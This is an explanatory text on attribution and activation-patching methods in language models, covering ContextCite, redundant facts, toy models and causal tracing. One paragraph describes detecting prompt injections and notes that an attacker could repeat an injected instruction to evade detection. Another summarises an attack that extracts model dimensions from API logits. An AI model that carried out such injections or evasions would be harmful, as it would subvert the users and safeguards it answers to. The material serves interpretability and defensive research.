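Even exact leave-one-out scores can be misleading. Suppose that the context contains both "The capital of France is London" and "London is France's capital city", and that the model answers "London" with probability 0.70 whether the context includes both sentences or only one. Removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so each scores zero. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.02, a drop of 3.56 nats in log-probability.

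A linear fit does better here because about a quarter of its random masks remove both sentences, but it cannot represent the fact that either sentence alone is enough. To show the effect of this limitation, the table compares this context with one in which the model needs both sentences, "The capital of France is the city codenamed Alpha" and "Alpha is the codename of London". It gives the probability of "London" in each case and the resulting scores. The linear fit uses all four masks and no penalty.

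| | Two copies of the fact | Two halves of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences kept | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only the first kept | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Only the second kept | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Neither kept | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence (nats) | 0 | 3.56 |
| Linear weight of each sentence (logits) | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The linear weights are identical in the two cases, and each sentence gets half of the full effect of 4.74 logits. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell whether deleting one sentence would change the answer.

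The linear fit also starts to underestimate the total effect when more sentences state the same fact. If five sentences state it, only one random removal in 32 takes out all five, so a run of 32 removals will include about one of these on average. Each sentence then has an expected weight of 4.74/16, or 0.30, and the five together account for less than a third of the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that linearity might fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest holding back a few removals to test the fit.

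The shortcuts in AttriBoT have the same problem. If the two copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero at the first stage and the method may discard both. ARC-JSD, which scores a sentence by the Jensen–Shannon divergence that removing it causes, would also give each copy a score of zero.

Real documents often state a fact more than once, as when a summary repeats a figure or a sentence restates a chart. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long PDF documents from a standard benchmark. For 19.5 per cent of the 154 questions in their test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark marked as its source. They then selected questions with such copies and gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy. Of the answers that had been correct, 76 to 94 per cent stayed correct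 when they masked only the marked location, compared with 20 to 53 per cent when they masked every known copy. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the drop was large in all four.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on these pages with a text-only model. The marked passage scored about a third of what a passage scored when its fact appeared only once. Together, the copies scored about as much as that single passage, so the method had split the credit among them.

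Joint removal shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but it requires choosing which sentences to remove together. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and far more larger groups. Yuan and colleagues used the content to narrow the search. They had a vision-language model write down the fact in the marked region and look for other regions that stated it, then masked them all. For three of the models, this closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one location and masking every copy that human-checked annotation had found.

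Removing both copies together still does not show which one the model used. If either sentence is enough on its own, the model could have taken "London" from one or from both, and the outputs after removing the first, the second or both would be the same in each case. Redundant components inside the network create a similar problem for interventions.

### When the model already knows the answer

A fact stored in the weights works like another copy, except that no edit to the prompt can remove it. A sentence that states what the model already knows will therefore score near zero even if it fully supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that this follows from their definition, and Trinh and colleagues tested it by controlling what the models knew.

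In one study, researchers fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and assembled 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning. The researchers compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places carry most of the weight. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33. For the three methods that score passages by the response's log-probability, the scores also shifted downwards after fine-tuning.

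Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a failure, on the grounds that a passage carries the same knowledge whether or not the model has already learned it. Under the contributive definition, however, a lower score is correct because the passage now makes less difference to the response. The low score is not evidence that the passage is irrelevant. The near-random agreement at the bottom of the range may also have other causes, such as already noisy rankings or side effects of fine-tuning.

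In a second test, Trinh and colleagues examined whether the scores could show where the knowledge came from. They adapted each method to label every passage as already learned or new. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would get half right. The best method got 52 per cent right.

Abbas and colleagues found much the same on claims whose origin they had established by changing dates. They measured how well each method separated remembered claims from claims taken from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested. Comparing the model's predictions at the date token with and without the whole context scored 0.79 on average.

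That comparison mostly shows whether the model knew the answer, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without context for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. Replacing a fact, as in the France prompt, is a better way than removing it to tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's prior knowledge. But the model is then responding to a false passage, and it might have treated the true one differently.

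### Checking citations, pruning context and finding planted text

When attribution cites a sentence, two runs, one with the sentence and one without it, are enough to check whether it affected the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the sentence may be duplicated elsewhere in the context or state something the model already knew, so the next step is to remove any other copies, or to change the fact and ask again.

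Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attribution to help a model check its own answers. For 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, they used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences supported the answer. Its judgements separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better than when it checked against the whole context. The method combines the two kinds of attribution by first finding the text that caused the answer and then checking whether that text supports it.

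Accuracy also improved on both benchmarks when the researchers pruned the context to the highest-scoring sentences and had the model answer again. Their explanation is that the model had often found the right sentences the first time but misinterpreted them because of irrelevant material nearby. Pruning cannot help when the model relied on the wrong sentences, because it keeps those sentences.

Attribution is also well suited to finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. A successful injection changes the output, so removing it should change the output back. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time, although some test sets were small (one had 20 handwritten attacks and another had 22 computer-optimised ones). It was less reliable when the planted text changed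 the response only subtly. In one case, an instruction to mention 10-ball pool added a single false detail to an otherwise normal answer about a player, and other sentences scored higher. An attacker could also repeat the instruction in several places, which would spread the score across the copies and make each one look less important.

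## Why a change in output cannot identify the layer or component

Context attribution can show that the sentence "The capital of France is London" caused the answer "London", but not which layer brought "London" to the last position. Running it on more prompts would not help. This is easy to check with three toy models that have different internals but identical outputs.

### Three models with the same outputs

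The three toy models are 12-layer transformers with the same weights except in two attention heads, one in layer 2 and one in layer 8. Both heads can copy the city's name from the sentence about France to the last position, and the models differ only in how strongly each head writes. Let *u(x)* be the vector that one full copy adds to the residual stream at the last position on prompt *x*. The layer-2 head adds *a* · *u(x)* and the layer-8 head adds (1 − *a*) · *u(x)*. The layer-2 head does all the copying in model 1, where *a* is 1, and the layer-8 head does all of it in model 2, where *a* is 0. In model 3, *a* is ½, so each head adds half of *u(x)*.

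Both heads take their input from the original token vectors, and no component reads what the layer-2 head has written until the layer-8 head has added its share. (The toy models also leave out the rescaling that real models apply between layers.) Once both heads have written, the copied part of the residual stream is

*a* · *u(x)* + (1 − *a*) · *u(x)* = *u(x)*

in all three models, on every prompt.

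The France prompt is the clean prompt, and replacing "London" with "Rome" gives the corrupted one. On both prompts, the network apart from the copying heads contributes −2 to the London-minus-Paris logit difference. On the clean prompt, the heads copy "London", which adds 5 to that difference. On the corrupted prompt they copy "Rome", which does not change it.

| London minus Paris (logits) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
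|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 head, clean prompt | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Layer-8 head, clean prompt | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Everything else, clean prompt | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Output on the clean prompt | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Output on the corrupted prompt | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In every model, London is about 20 times as probable as Paris on the clean prompt, and Paris is about 7 times as probable as London on the corrupted one. The total effect, the change in the output measure when the whole prompt goes from corrupted to clean, is 5 logits in each model.

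The models also agree on every other prompt, because their final vectors are the same. The log-probability drop, total variation, the two divergences and the persuasion scores depend only on output probabilities, so each is the same for all three models. For any given mask, ContextCite would get the same probability from each model, so it would fit the same weights. More prompts or removals would only make the estimates of these shared values more precise.

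The output on the France prompt gives one equation, *d₂* + *d₈* = 5, for the contributions of the two heads. Each further prompt adds one equation and two more unknowns. *a* does not have to lie between 0 and 1. If *a* = 3, the layer-2 head adds 15 logits and the layer-8 head subtracts 10. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations fix it uniquely. Outputs fix the total effect, but many divisions between the heads give the same total, so the division is not identifiable from outputs.

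*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification and notes that a similar limit on behavioural evidence led cognitive scientists to start using brain imaging. Patching only the layer-2 head would distinguish the three toy models, but access to a model's internals does not always narrow the explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found several circuits in one small network that each reproduced its behaviour.

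Full-sized transformers can also produce the same outputs with a computation moved to a different layer. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) proves that one can insert a new layer at any depth without changing the model's outputs, by setting the output matrices of the new attention heads and MLP to zero. If the model copies the city's name in layer 16, inserting a new layer before it moves that step to layer 17.

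### What the architecture can rule out

Someone who knows a model's architecture can use that knowledge together with its outputs to rule out some components. In a standard transformer, for example, the MLPs cannot be what carries "London" to the last position. Some tasks also need more than one attention layer.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved this for a task much like looking up a word in a list. At each token, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token and output whatever followed it. After "mango wood apple stone mango", the answer is "wood". A transformer with one attention layer can do this on inputs of *n* tokens only if the product

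number of heads × embedding dimension × bits of precision

grows at least in proportion to *n*. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed while the precision grows with the logarithm of *n*.

The proof turns the one-layer transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has *k* bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least *k* bits. In the transformer's input, Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. The correct output at the end is the bit Bob wants.

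In a single layer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the tokens. Alice can compute her tokens' share of that average without knowing where Bob put his question mark, so for each head she needs to send only this partial average and the sum of its weights. If the product above were small, her message would be shorter than *k* bits, which is impossible. A second layer avoids the problem because a head in the first layer can attach a record of the previous token to each token.

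So if a model with small layers performs this task on long inputs, at least two of its attention layers must take part. This rules out explanations that involve only one attention layer, but a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and the theorem does not show which layers are involved. The bound is also loose for models of realistic size. With 32 heads, an embedding dimension of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three values is about 2.1 million, so the theorem rules out a single layer only for inputs of millions of tokens.

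Proofs for deeper models need other techniques. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives evidence that no short message of Alice's kind can reproduce the output of every two-layer transformer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) allows several rounds of messages and obtains a lower bound for multi-layer models on a task that applies several functions in sequence. Such bounds show how large or deep a model must be, but a model that is deeper than necessary can still carry out the steps in many different layers.

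### What the logits reveal about the last layer

A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also computes a logit for every token at each prompt, not only for London and Paris. These 32,000 logits contain some information about the model's internals.

The unembedding matrix maps a final vector of *h* dimensions to a much larger number of logits. The logits from all prompts therefore lie in a subspace of at most *h* dimensions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected the logits for more than *h* random prompts and counted the independent directions among them. For Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the count was 757, although the vector has 768 entries, because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

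The method also worked on commercial models. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for its babbage model, and OpenAI confirmed both. For less than 20 dollars, the researchers also recovered both models' unembedding matrices, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the same property in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack by Carlini and colleagues harder.

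The logits cannot show which layer or component caused a change in output, because the unembedding matrix acts on the final vector, after every head and MLP has added its contribution. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that if two models have final vectors of the same width and give the same logits on every input, then under mild conditions one model's final vectors are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. (If the output layer also adds constants, the transformation may include a shift.) The two models can otherwise differ arbitrarily in architecture and weights. We can therefore infer a great deal about the final sum from outputs, but this does not distinguish the toy models, which have the same final sum and differ only in its terms.

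### Recovering the weights from outputs

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer. If a researcher could recover all of a model's weights from its outputs, they could also find where it computes its use of context, by rebuilding the network and intervening on the copy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the mathematics of whether a network's function determines its weights. In general it does not, but for some kinds of network it does, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons.

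Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved that in a simplified attention network of any depth, for almost all weights, the function the network computes determines the score matrix of every layer. The score matrix sets how much attention each token pays to the others. Each layer of the network has one head, every token can attend to every other, and there are no MLPs and no residual stream through which information could bypass a layer. Unlike in the toy models, the outputs of this network contain the information about each layer separately.

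The proof starts from an input in which all tokens have the same vector. Attention only takes averages, so it leaves this input unchanged. If the tokens are then spread apart by a small amount *ε*, a softmax layer moves their average by order *ε*² and shrinks the spread passed to the next layer to order *ε*³. The second layer therefore moves the average by order (*ε*³)², or *ε*⁶, the third by *ε*¹⁸ and the fourth by *ε*⁵⁴. Because each layer's effect first appears at a different power of *ε*, one can work out the first layer, subtract its effect, and go on to the next.

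These effects soon become too small to measure. If *ε* is 0.1 and the other factors are close to 1, the second layer moves the average by about a millionth and the third by about 10⁻¹⁸, while standard double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits. Konda acknowledges that the proof does not supply a numerically stable procedure. For some exceptional weights, no precision would be enough. If one layer makes all the token vectors equal whatever the input, the layers after it have no effect on the output, so their score matrices could be anything.

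A user of a language model cannot start this procedure, because the model accepts whole tokens, not vectors that can be changed by *ε*. Carlini and colleagues gave this as one reason existing methods for extracting weights do not work on production models. Those methods target small networks built from ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero. Language models are far larger, contain attention and residual connections, often use other functions instead of ReLUs, and return outputs of limited precision.

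Theory does not guarantee that the weights can be recovered from the function in larger classes of network either. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) studied ReLU networks without attention. They proved that whenever the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, the function determines the weights throughout some region of weight settings, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. But they also constructed networks with no redundant neurons whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

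### The attribution blind spot

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document was also in the training data, outputs cannot show even whether the model read its answer in the context or remembered it. They looked for a signal in the activations instead.

The study covered nine variants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 250 short passages from WikiMIA, a benchmark made from Wikipedia. Half were "members", passages old enough that the training data probably included them, and half were newer "non-members". The model continued each passage twice, once with the full passage in the prompt and once without it. A simple classifier then compared the two runs to predict whether the passage was a member.

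Some of the classifier's features came from outputs, namely the difference in meaning between the two continuations and the KL divergence between the next-token distributions. The rest came from the residual stream. For each selected layer, Yu and colleagues took the vector at the last position in both runs and computed

shift = (vector with passage − vector without passage) · *v*

where *v* is the direction in which these differences varied most across 100 of the passages. This gives one number per layer.

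Each score below is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, the first row gives the best score from three standard measures of how probable the passage itself is under the model.

| Features | Range over nine models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the passage | 0.55–0.60 | 0.57 |
| Output differences | 0.42–0.68 | 0.58 |
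| Internal shifts | 0.70–0.95 | 0.83 |
| Output differences and internal shifts | 0.71–0.95 | 0.84 |

The internal shifts clearly separated the passages better than the output features did. But the output features reduced whole texts and probability distributions to a few numbers, while the classifier received 10 to 23 internal numbers. Classifiers trained on complete final-layer vectors scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on three of the models, although with only 50 passages each. The logits are a fixed function of the final vector and preserve nearly all its information, so the full logits from the same two runs would have contained much the same signal. The experiment therefore shows that these particular summaries of the output left out that signal.

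As a control, Yu and colleagues paired each member with the non-member closest to it in topic, and the scores of the three models they checked changed by less than 0.06. Scores returned to chance when they shuffled the member labels, and four different prompt wordings gave similar results. The method also worked for summaries and question answering, and it scored 0.84 to 0.97 on BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts.

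They did not test how well the wording of the passages alone separates the two groups. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, had already done this for both benchmarks with classifiers that count words and use no language model. On WikiMIA, such a classifier correctly identified 94.7 per cent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the non-members. On BookMIA, it scored 0.91 on the scale used in the table. *Leak It* (2026) repeated the WikiMIA test and reports a score of 0.97, higher than the internal shifts achieved in any of the nine models.

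Old and new passages mention different dates and events, and a model's activations reflect what it reads. The internal shifts may therefore have separated old text from new text even if the model remembered none of it. Matching passages by topic does not remove this difference, since two passages about the same sport can come from different years. Shuffling the labels and varying the prompt do not remove it either, because the first tests for overfitting and the second leaves the passages unchanged.

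The results on a third benchmark, MIMIR, fit this explanation. *Leak It* describes MIMIR's members and non-members as coming from the same distribution. It found that detecting dates in the text worked little better than chance on MIMIR (0.56), while counting words scored 0.65. The internal shifts scored between 0.49 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the internal shifts' failure to members and non-members coming from different collections of text, but elsewhere in their paper they describe both as Wikipedia articles with comparable distributions.

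The membership labels are also doubtful. The paper labels passages from after February 2018 as non-members, meaning absent from the training data, but all nine models came out in 2024 and may well have trained on them. Even if the labels were right, a model that had seen a passage in training could still have read it from the prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their method cannot certify which source any single response used.

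### Why a readable signal is not a location

The same study separated members from non-members best at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B, layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 6 and 21 of 48, which tied, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A classifier can read information that the model itself never uses, so these results do not establish where the models distinguish memory from context.

Suppose we add a head to layer 5 of toy model 2 that copies "London" into a direction of the residual stream that no later component reads and the unembedding matrix ignores. A classifier trained on the vector after layer 5 could then name the city perfectly, but switching the new head off would not change any output, and the layer-8 head would still supply all 5 logits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a more extreme example, in which a simple classifier could predict whether film reviews were positive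 or negative, with better than trivial accuracy, from the activations of a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Yu and colleagues then intervened by adding noise to the models' layers. In Qwen, layers 6 and 21 had classified passages equally well, but a little noise in layer 6 lowered the full method's score by 0.30, while the same noise in layer 21 lowered it by only 0.02. In Llama, noise in the layer that had separated the passages best had almost no effect, and noise throughout layers 25 to 31 lowered the score by at most 0.02. Noise in the first eight layers lowered it by about 0.4, even though they included the layer that had separated the passages worst. Every later layer depends on those early ones, so damage there would disrupt almost any computation.

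The researchers also tried activation patching, replacing the vector at the last position with its value from the run without the passage. This changed the score by less than 0.01. They suggest that later layers recovered the missing information from other positions, which the noise had also disturbed.

All of these interventions, however, measured how well the classifier could still tell members from non-members. A large drop shows that noise damaged the features the classifier relied on, but the model might still have given the same answer. To test whether the model itself relies on layer 6, one would have to intervene there and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes.

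## Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs. For the France prompt, they would be:

1. The clean run. The model processes the prompt containing "London", and the experimenter stores the activations of the components under study in a cache.
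2. The corrupted run. The model processes the prompt with "Rome" in place of "London", and the experimenter records the output.
3. The patched run. The model processes the "Rome" prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, the experimenter overwrites its activation with the cached value from the clean run. All later layers compute from the new value.

Let *Y* be the output measure, here the London-minus-Paris logit difference, and let *c* be the chosen component. Then

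total effect = *Y*(clean run) − *Y*(corrupted run)

indirect effect of *c* = *Y*(corrupted run with *c* patched) − *Y*(corrupted run)

fraction recovered = indirect effect of *c* / total effect

A fraction of 1 means patching this one component restores the full clean score, and 0 means the patch changes nothing. The fraction is negative if the patch moves the score away from the clean score, and above 1 if it moves the score past it. The fraction becomes meaningless when the total effect is close to zero, so the two prompts have to produce clearly different scores.

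This procedure can distinguish the three toy models, which have identical outputs on every prompt. In the corrupted run, both heads copy "Rome" and the logit difference is −2. Patching the layer-2 head restores that head's clean contribution, while the layer-8 head still copies "Rome".

| London minus Paris (logits) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Corrupted run | −2 | −2 | −2 |
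| Corrupted run, layer-2 head patched | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Indirect effect of the layer-2 head | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Fraction recovered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The experimenter still reads all of these numbers from the model's output, but now intervenes inside the model. Editing the prompt changes both heads' contributions at once, so it measures only their sum. Patching changes one head's contribution and leaves the other as it was. In model 3, the patched run combines half a copy of "London" with half a copy of "Rome", a mixture that neither prompt would produce.

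Each component needs its own patched run. Testing every head and MLP output at every position of one short prompt takes 14,784 runs in the 32-layer model described earlier, so researchers also use attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation.

### Origins

The formulas come from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the paths through which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The drug affects patients' health directly, and also indirectly, because they take aspirin for the headaches and the aspirin affects their health too. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

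Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 models. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent after "The nurse said that". When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it had with "man". They also intervened on attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

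*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used the same kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The network, based on BERT, judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "pugs" for "dogs". The algorithm works out how the two words are related and reverses the result if the sentence contains "not". If a vector in the network stores the relation between the words, replacing that vector with one from an example with the opposite relation should reverse the network's judgement.

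They narrowed the search to 36 vectors, chose the most promising one and swapped it between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in all. The results matched the algorithm on every pair within several subsets of the data, but the largest subset had only 98 of the 2,678 examples. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) generalized the approach into a test of whether a simple causal model describes a trained network.

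In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the method to study stored facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". For the corrupted run, they kept the words but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They then restored clean activations one place at a time, a procedure they named causal tracing.

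Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half the total effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts while the model processes the subject's name.

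They checked this by restoring the residual-stream vector while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs, as expected if the MLPs in between do the retrieval. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated causal tracing on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that early attention layers had larger effects in Qwen-based models than in GPT-based ones.

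These experiments concern parametric knowledge. The prompts do not contain the answers, so the results do not show where a model would use an answer given in the context.

### Denoising and noising

Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how far the score falls. For the layer-2 head of the toy models, noising lowers the score by 5, 0 and 2.5 logits, the same amounts that denoising restores. The two results match because the heads' contributions add up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows how much the results can differ when the contributions do not add up.

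Suppose two heads can each carry "London" to the last position, and one copy has the same effect as two. Denoising either head restores the answer, but noising either head doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the name. If the answer requires both heads, noising either one removes the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

| Patching one of two heads | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
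|---|---|---|
| Denoising: fraction of the effect restored | 1 | 0 |
| Noising: fraction of the effect lost | 0 | 1 |

Denoising therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. An experimenter would miss both heads in the left-hand column by using only noising, and both in the right-hand column by using only denoising.

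Denoising can identify a component but miss others that it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" if both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Denoising the head doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron restores it completely, because the neuron's cached activation already reflects both words. Noising would identify both the head and the neuron.

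The difference between the two directions also has an exact form. Define the direct effect as the change in *Y* when the prompt goes from corrupted to clean but component *c* keeps its corrupted value. Then

loss from noising *c* = total effect − direct effect

Denoising measures the indirect effect, so the two directions give the same number only if the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly added up to the total for gender bias, and called this surprising in such a nonlinear model.

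For some prompt pairs, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary. Putting an activation from the "London" run into the "Rome" run both denoises "London" and noises "Rome". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles this by denoising in both directions. The study used 160 prompt pairs in which Qwen3-4B favoured the short term on one prompt and the long term on the other. It reports the two directions separately because the model may not represent the two preferences symmetrically.

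### Replacing words or adding noise

Replacing "London" with "Rome" gives the model another ordinary prompt, while adding noise to the embedding of "London", as in causal tracing, gives it a vector that corresponds to no word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The effect of patching MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

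Noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compared the methods on the same 30 prompts, in which trigger words made a model switch from English to French. Patching recovered substantially less of the effect when the corrupted run used noise than when it used neutral words.

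Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a task that GPT-2 small solves by copying a name from the context. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Three attention heads, which they call name movers, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name.

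On clean prompts, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they instead added noise to the second "John", the heads placed 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention. This recovered the entire logit difference when the name had been replaced, but only about half of it when noise had been added.

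The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. When they reduced the noise to one standard deviation, the model kept most of its ability to answer, so the total effect was too small to trace.

Patching position by position requires two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studied four ways of corrupting a prompt, but limited its patching experiments to replaced words and misspellings because dropped words and added distractors changed the number of tokens. For the same reason, an experimenter cannot remove the first sentence of the France prompt and then patch every position, although the last positions of the two prompts still correspond.

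Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever the prompts allow it, and noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

### Logit difference or probability

Components' contributions to the logit difference are additive, apart from the rescaling between layers, but their effects on probabilities are not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

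In toy model 3, each head supplies half of the 5 logits. If London and Paris were the only possible answers, the logit differences of −2, +0.5 and +3 would give London probabilities of 0.12, 0.62 and 0.95. Patching either head alone would recover 60 per cent of the rise in probability, so the two scores would sum to 120 per cent. If we measured only which answer was ahead, each head would score 100 per cent, because a difference of +0.5 puts London ahead.

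Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads. Zhang and Nanda tried to detect them by denoising, with the second "John" replaced by "Mary". The original answer had a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the variation among the other heads. Both heads stood out when Zhang and Nanda measured the logit difference instead.

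The logit difference can mislead too, since it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. Suppose the difference is London minus Rome, and it is −5 in the corrupted run and +5 in the clean run. A patch that destroyed all information about both cities would bring the difference to 0, which counts as recovering half the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's logit separately to rule this out.

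The choice of the second token also determines what the difference measures. London minus Rome shows which city's name reached the last position, while London minus Paris shows whether the answer from the context scores higher than the stored one.

### One layer or several

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. The MLP peak they plot at layer 17 therefore refers to layers 13 to 22 together.

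Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching all the MLP layers in such a window at once has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. With the same noise and probability measure as Meng and colleagues, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

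One possible reason is that when the experimenter restores only layer 15, the MLPs just after it still compute their outputs largely from corrupted information, and a wider window replaces those outputs too. The layers may also together produce a large change that none of them produces alone. In either case, a peak for a window is evidence about the group of layers and doesn't show that the middle layer is special. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

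### The residual stream

An experimenter can patch anything from the whole residual stream at one position down to one neuron. Patching the residual stream is a common first step because it takes few runs, but some of its results follow from the architecture alone. The model computes its answer from the last position's vector after the final layer, so restoring that vector always restores the answer completely. Restoring all positions after any one layer also restores the answer completely, because the later layers have no other input.

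The informative result is the layer where recovery begins or ends. The table shows the fraction recovered in the toy models when the experimenter restores the residual stream at one position after a given layer.

| Position and layer restored | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "London", after layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "London", after layer 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "London", after layer 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
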